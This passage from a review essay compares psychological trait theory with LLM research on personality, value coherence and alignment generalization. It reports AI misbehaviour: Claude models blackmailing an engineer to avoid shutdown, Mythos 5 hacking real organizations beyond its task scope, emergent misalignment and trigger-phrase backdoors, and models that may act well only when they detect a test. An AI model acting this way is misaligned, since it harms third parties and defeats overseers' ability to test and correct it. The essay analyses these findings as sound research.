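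More surprisingly, models gave more variable answers when they reasoned step by step first, apparently because they produced a different justification each time. Many also became more confident in each answer. Leaving earlier questions and answers in the conversation made models of at least 50 billion parameters more consistent and smaller models much less consistent, although only four models were in the larger group. Rewriting the items to suit chatbots did not reduce the variation. By contrast, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports coherent and relatively stable profiles, with personality traits steadier than scores for psychiatric symptoms.

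In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied contexts that might reasonably affect personality. They told four LLMs and two agent systems that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had experienced one of six life events, and then gave them a Big Five questionnaire. Without these contexts, scores hardly varied when the questionnaire was repeated. In the divorce context, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, on scales with a maximum of 60. Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rose by more than 14.

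The researchers report that these changes are often at least ten times as large as those in people, although they call the human comparison qualitative. More importantly, the prompts told the models to take the event into account. A model that describes itself as anxious and withdrawn after reading that it is divorced is following instructions, which is closer to controllability than to an unexpected perspective shift.

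Yu and colleagues also found that the software around a model can affect its stability. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points when they placed the model in a new setting. In AutoGen, an agent system running on the same model, the score fell by nearly 20 points in several settings. A developer who tests a model on its own may therefore learn little about how stable it will be in a finished product.

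Shaw and colleagues also tested irrelevant context, but measured moral choices instead of personality. They put short stories with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant mood before moral dilemmas, describing, for example, a picnic or a foul smell. When the dilemma had an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the moral action by over 30 percentage points on average.

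That figure comes from a very small model, and the mood of the story explains only part of it. The gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was not much more than about 10 points in any model, so most of Llama's drop came from adding any story at all. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four models, showed no significant change when it judged other people's conduct. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect on the obvious dilemmas, even though it made questionnaire answers more variable in PERSIST. Reasoning may make a model harder to push in one direction while adding random variation to its answers.

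### The case for coherent values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that LLMs have coherent value systems, and that more capable models have more coherent ones. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The models had to answer A or B. They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders.

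They then tested whether a single ranking could explain all the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome x has a utility, or degree of desirability, that varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that an LLM prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal averages give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as x pulls ahead. The better this formula predicts choices it was not fitted to, the more coherent the preferences are.

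The fit improved steadily with scale. Another sign of coherence is the absence of cycles, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z but also z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When answering open-ended questions, these models also named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

These preferences also stayed similar when the context changed. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities correlated highly across seven languages, different wordings, typing errors and different labels for the options. They barely changed when long, unrelated software logs came before the question. Mazeika and colleagues put this technical material before an ordinary question, whereas Kovač and colleagues had turned the question itself into code, so the result need not contradict the effect of C++ on GPT-3.5. The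 closest match in the earlier experiment is the music paragraphs, which also had little effect on GPT-3.5's priorities. The range of outcomes also raises the correlations, because it includes easy comparisons: almost any ranking will put a kayak above an asteroid.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that much of what looks like a model's values comes from how researchers ask the questions. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the full answer, often changed the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries.

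Khan and colleagues also re-examined the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When they offered a five-point scale with "no preference" as the midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison among 11 countries. When they removed that option, it again favoured some countries over others.

This undermines the claim about lives but not most of the case for coherence, because Khan and colleagues did not retest the other outcomes or the rate of cycles. The neutral answer also does not prove that GPT-4o has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny one if asked directly, and training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal. The forced choices poorly predict what GPT-4o will do when it can decline to rank people, but they could still matter in a task where it must choose,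 such as deciding who gets the last dose of a medicine.

Coherent values also do not necessarily distinguish one model from another. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable, probably because they learn from similar text.

### Variation that repeats

Almost all of these studies treat any change as instability. Unlike Mischel and Shoda's camp study, none was designed to test for if–then profiles. An LLM that always scored low on benevolence when a question was in C++ and high when it was in a chat would fail a test of whether scores stay the same across contexts, even though its scores would be easy to predict.

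In their 2023 paper, Kovač and colleagues came close to testing whether GPT-3.5's shifts between contexts are repeatable. For each value, they ranked the contexts by GPT-3.5's score and correlated the rankings between pairs of answer orders. The correlations averaged .42 for chat topics, .54 for text formats and .48 for music genres. The researchers classed this as low stability, but when Mischel and Shoda calculated much the same thing for children across five situations, their highest average was .47. GPT-3.5's shifts were therefore partly repeatable. The very large values of Cohen's d also suggest this, because a shift five times the standard deviation across answer orders must appear in nearly all of them.

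It is too early to call this an if–then profile, for two reasons. Mischel and Shoda removed the effect that each situation had on children in general, whereas GPT-3.5's figures include any effect that C++ has on LLMs in general. Every repetition also used the same music paragraphs, so another article about jazz might have had a different effect.

Shaw and colleagues also predicted the direction of the change. They expected unpleasant stories to make moral choices less likely and pleasant ones to make them more likely, and they were mostly right. But a response that most models share is an effect of the situation. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B, which became less likely to choose the moral action after stories of every mood. To test whether this is a stable feature of that model, researchers could split the stories for each mood into two sets and see whether Llama differs from the other models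 in the same way on both.

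## What alignment needs from stable traits and what training delivers

Psychologists defended traits partly by averaging behavior over many acts. Averaging is less useful in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended, because safety can depend on a single act. A model with access to a company's servers may do good work all year and then delete the customer database.

Suppose that a model misbehaves half the time in one kind of situation, which makes up 0.1% of its prompts, and never misbehaves anywhere else. Its overall failure rate is 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.05%. If testers give it 1,000 prompts chosen at random, the chance that they see no failure at all is

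(1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 0.61

If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 2,000, testers would need about 6,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Once released, the same model would misbehave about 500 times a day if it answered a million prompts a day.

With enough prompts, testers could measure the 0.05% failure rate precisely, but a model that slips at random once in 2,000 prompts would have the same average. The model whose failures are concentrated in one situation is more dangerous, because anyone who wants it to misbehave can look for that situation and then succeed half the time. It is also easier to test if the testers know where to look, since ten tests in that situation would miss the failure only about one time in a thousand.

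Even in the right situation, a test can miss bad behavior if it is run only a few times. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise 43 times. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of those runs and affected real people and organizations. At that rate, someone who ran the exercise five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

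### What should stay the same

Alignment needs a model to have an if–then profile that people know in advance and approve of, not to behave the same way everywhere. A good assistant is gentle with someone in mourning and brisk with someone debugging code. Even hacking is sometimes right, since companies pay security testers to break into their systems. A model that does this work should attack systems whose owners have agreed, and no others, so a score for its average willingness to hack would be useless.

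Some parts of that profile should be the same in every situation. Tone and role may vary, but a model should never deceive the people it works for or help with serious harm. Rank-order stability is not enough for these traits, since the most honest of ten models may still lie too often.

The stability that alignment needs conflicts with the wish for controllable models. A novelist wants a convincing villain, and a researcher simulating a survey wants respondents with values unlike the assistant's. A model would score best on Kovač and colleagues' controllability measure if it took up any values on request, including an extreme attachment to power. The conflict is smaller if a persona changes what the characters say but not how the model treats people outside the story. A model can write a swindler's lies as dialogue without swindling its user. But if a fictional chemist recites a recipe for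 nerve gas that works, it also works outside the fiction, so limits on what characters may say have to depend on what readers could do with the text as well as on who is supposed to be speaking.

There is also a safety argument for controllability. Developers make mistakes, and a model whose values nobody could change would keep any mistaken ones. This argument supports letting developers retrain a model, but not letting every user's prompt override its honesty.

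### Global and local traits

The philosopher John Doris doubted that most people have virtues such as compassion, but he thought they have narrower ones. He distinguished global traits, which show in every situation where they are relevant, from local traits such as honesty in exams. A student with only the local trait never cheats in an exam but might keep a lost wallet. Safety training is meant to produce global traits, and researchers have tested how often it produces local ones instead.

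In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the scenario had them act on their own with tools such as email. The researchers think this difference largely explains the blackmail. In Doris's terms, the models had learned a local trait of behaving well in chats.

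The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal. Average misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the training responses also included reasoning about the ethics of the choice.

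Training worked better still on examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed what the user should do. This brought misbehaviour close to zero with 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), while examples resembling the tests took about 85 million to do as well. Training on advice also improved the model's results on a broader automated audit. However, the responses had to be good. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

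This is probably because different traits can produce the same act. An AI that declines to sabotage a rival may care about honesty, or it may only have learned to avoid one kind of trap. An explanation of the act rules out some of these possibilities. But Kutasov and colleagues admit that they do not fully understand why their methods work, and their audit covers only a finite set of situations. The results show a broader trait than before, but it could still be far from global.

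They also found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Models trained on documents about the constitution still answered "what do you think" and "what does Claude think" differently, as did the later Claude Opus 4.5. Some of what training instils is therefore tied to a persona, and may be weaker when the model presents another one.

A model can get a perfect test score even if the trait being tested is local, appearing only in situations similar to those in training. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment unexpectedly dropped to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. Anthropic had trained that model on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

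Other fixes have generalized better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced these problems on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. However, researchers already knew how to measure these problems, and a model that becomes less deceptive on new tests of deception may not have improved in other ways.

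Attempts to shape a whole character have had less success. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, wrote this in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so the better training methods had evidently not solved the problem.

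### Bad behaviour that spreads

Training a model on one harmful behavior can make it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model also gave malicious advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The intention implied by the code apparently spread, which fits the finding that reasons matter. Sabotaging an unsuspecting user suggests a malicious character, unlike helping with a class.

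The two literatures judge generalization by different standards, so comparing them doesn't show that only vice generalizes. Betley and colleagues considered a 20% rate of unacceptable answers striking because the original rate was zero, even though 80% of answers were still acceptable. If safety training on one task had improved only 20% of answers on other tasks, most people would have called its effect narrow.

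The bad character also depended partly on the prompt. The model gave more misaligned answers when it had to write them in a format resembling code. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt, and it then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the phrase was there. That model has a very stable if–then profile, but a tester who did not know the phrase could sample many ordinary prompts without finding the misalignment.

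### Traits inside the model

Researchers can examine an LLM's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to look for a counterpart to Mischel and Shoda's stable network of thoughts and feelings.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each Big Five trait, they prepared 500 pairs of reactions to the same situation, one typical of people high in the trait and one of people low in it. They then looked for features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than for the other. The conscientiousness feature, for example, was active in 347 of the 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of the others. After they reworded all the reactions, the counts were 349 and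 20, so the feature was not just responding to particular words.

They then turned one feature per trait up or down while the model advised users on a separate set of everyday situations. Each situation came with several options, and the score was the share of valid answers in which the model chose an option typical of people high in the trait.

| Trait | Feature turned down | Unchanged | Feature turned up |
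|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .63 | .71 | .78 |
| Conscientiousness | .83 | .87 | .90 |
| Extraversion | .40 | .45 | .66 |
| Neuroticism | .10 | .21 | .44 |
| Openness | .52 | .52 | .54 |

*Share of choices typical of people high in each trait, from Zhang and colleagues.*

At least 94% of the answers remained valid, so the changes did not come from breaking the model. But the effects were uneven, and the openness feature did almost nothing, whereas prompting the model to be more or less open moved the score between .40 and .62. The researchers had also chosen the features partly because adjusting them changed the model's answers to other questions, which makes some effect here less surprising. Each score is an average over situations, so it can't show whether a feature had a similar effect in all of them or a large effect in a few.

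A more basic objection is that being able to turn a trait up or down in a model does not show that the model has that trait. Alcohol makes many people talkative, but that does not mean talkativeness is one of their traits. An LLM needs some representation of neuroticism to write a convincing neurotic character, and turning it up shows only that the representation can influence what the model writes. To show that the model itself has the trait, researchers would have to measure the feature without altering it. They would need to find that its usual level stays similar across situations or varies between them in a repeatable way, and that this level predicts what the model does. For a trait in the psychologist's sense, the level would also have to differ between models.

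Two studies from Anthropic researchers and their collaborators come closer to this. For *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues told models either to show a trait such as sycophancy or to avoid it, and subtracted the average activations in one case from those in the other. This gave them a direction in the space of possible activations, which they could use to steer a model. They also measured where models lay along it without steering. A model's position just before it answered helped predict how strongly the answer would show the trait, and when further training moved a model along the direction, its behaviour usually changed to match. These results partly answer the objection, because the direction tracks changes that the researchers did not make by steering. But they concern how a trait changes from one prompt or round of training to the next, more than whether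 it lasts.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the default persona by comparing the activations of three open models as they played 275 roles. The main difference between the roles was how close they were to the ordinary assistant, with consultants and similar professionals at one end and ghosts and other fantastical beings at the other. Requests for help with code or writing kept the models near the assistant end. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, tended to move the models away from it, and harmful answers became more likely as they did. Limiting this movement made the models harder to manipulate with role-play prompts and did little damage to their abilities.

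This is the best internal evidence for a default persona, and it gives some indication of when models drift from that persona. A developer can therefore test a chatbot in long, emotional conversations rather than on a random sample of requests. The pattern may not distinguish one model from another, since all three drifted in similar conversations.

The internal basis of a trait may also depend on the topic. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) told two models with about 8 billion parameters to answer questions on 30 topics with a given trait or its opposite. They recorded which neurons (individual computing units) were active more often in one case than the other. For a single trait, these neurons differed between topics about as much as they differed between traits, while questions on the same topic produced similar patterns. Wei and colleagues see this as the situation–behaviour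 consistency that Mischel and Shoda described. But questions about cooking would probably activate similar neurons whether or not personality was involved. When the researchers steered models using the neurons for the relevant topic, the average trait score was 9.59 out of 10, against 9.43 for an earlier neuron-based method. The small gain suggests that much of what steers a trait is shared across many topics.

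### The situation as the model reads it

An if–then profile depends on how an individual interprets the situation, and testers may misjudge a model's interpretation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic investigated four cases in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet.

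Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite strong signs that they were real. When investigators later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. A quiz on telling real systems from simulated ones would therefore have poorly predicted what the model did in the middle of a task.

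The model's own earlier actions were also part of the situation. When the investigators replayed the incident and inserted a reminder to stay within the task, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time if three of its own turns came in between. Testers who give an instruction and check only the next response could easily overestimate how long the model will follow it.

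Replays can also show which features of a situation affect a model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. In replays of the original situation, it continued to engage with the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding proof that the company was real made almost no difference, leaving the rate at 67%. A notice that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and most of those cases involved only reading data. An explicit prohibition lowered it to zero. Testers could not have learned that permission was the feature that mattered by counting how often the model attacked.

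Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. None of them included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real or simulated. When Anthropic later built a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test cannot show what they would do if they believed the surroundings were real.

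The opposite error is at least as worrying, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers found cases in which the model's activations indicated awareness of being evaluated, although nothing it wrote mentioned this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method they used, which translates activations into text. Because a score of 0% means little if the model detects the test, Anthropic had already tried to reduce such awareness in Sonnet 4.5 by steering its activations.

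Without translations of a model's activations, researchers would have to rely on the reasoning it writes down, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The translations are not fully dependable either, because they sometimes contain made-up details. Testers can control the prompt, but they often still have to guess which situation the model has responded to.
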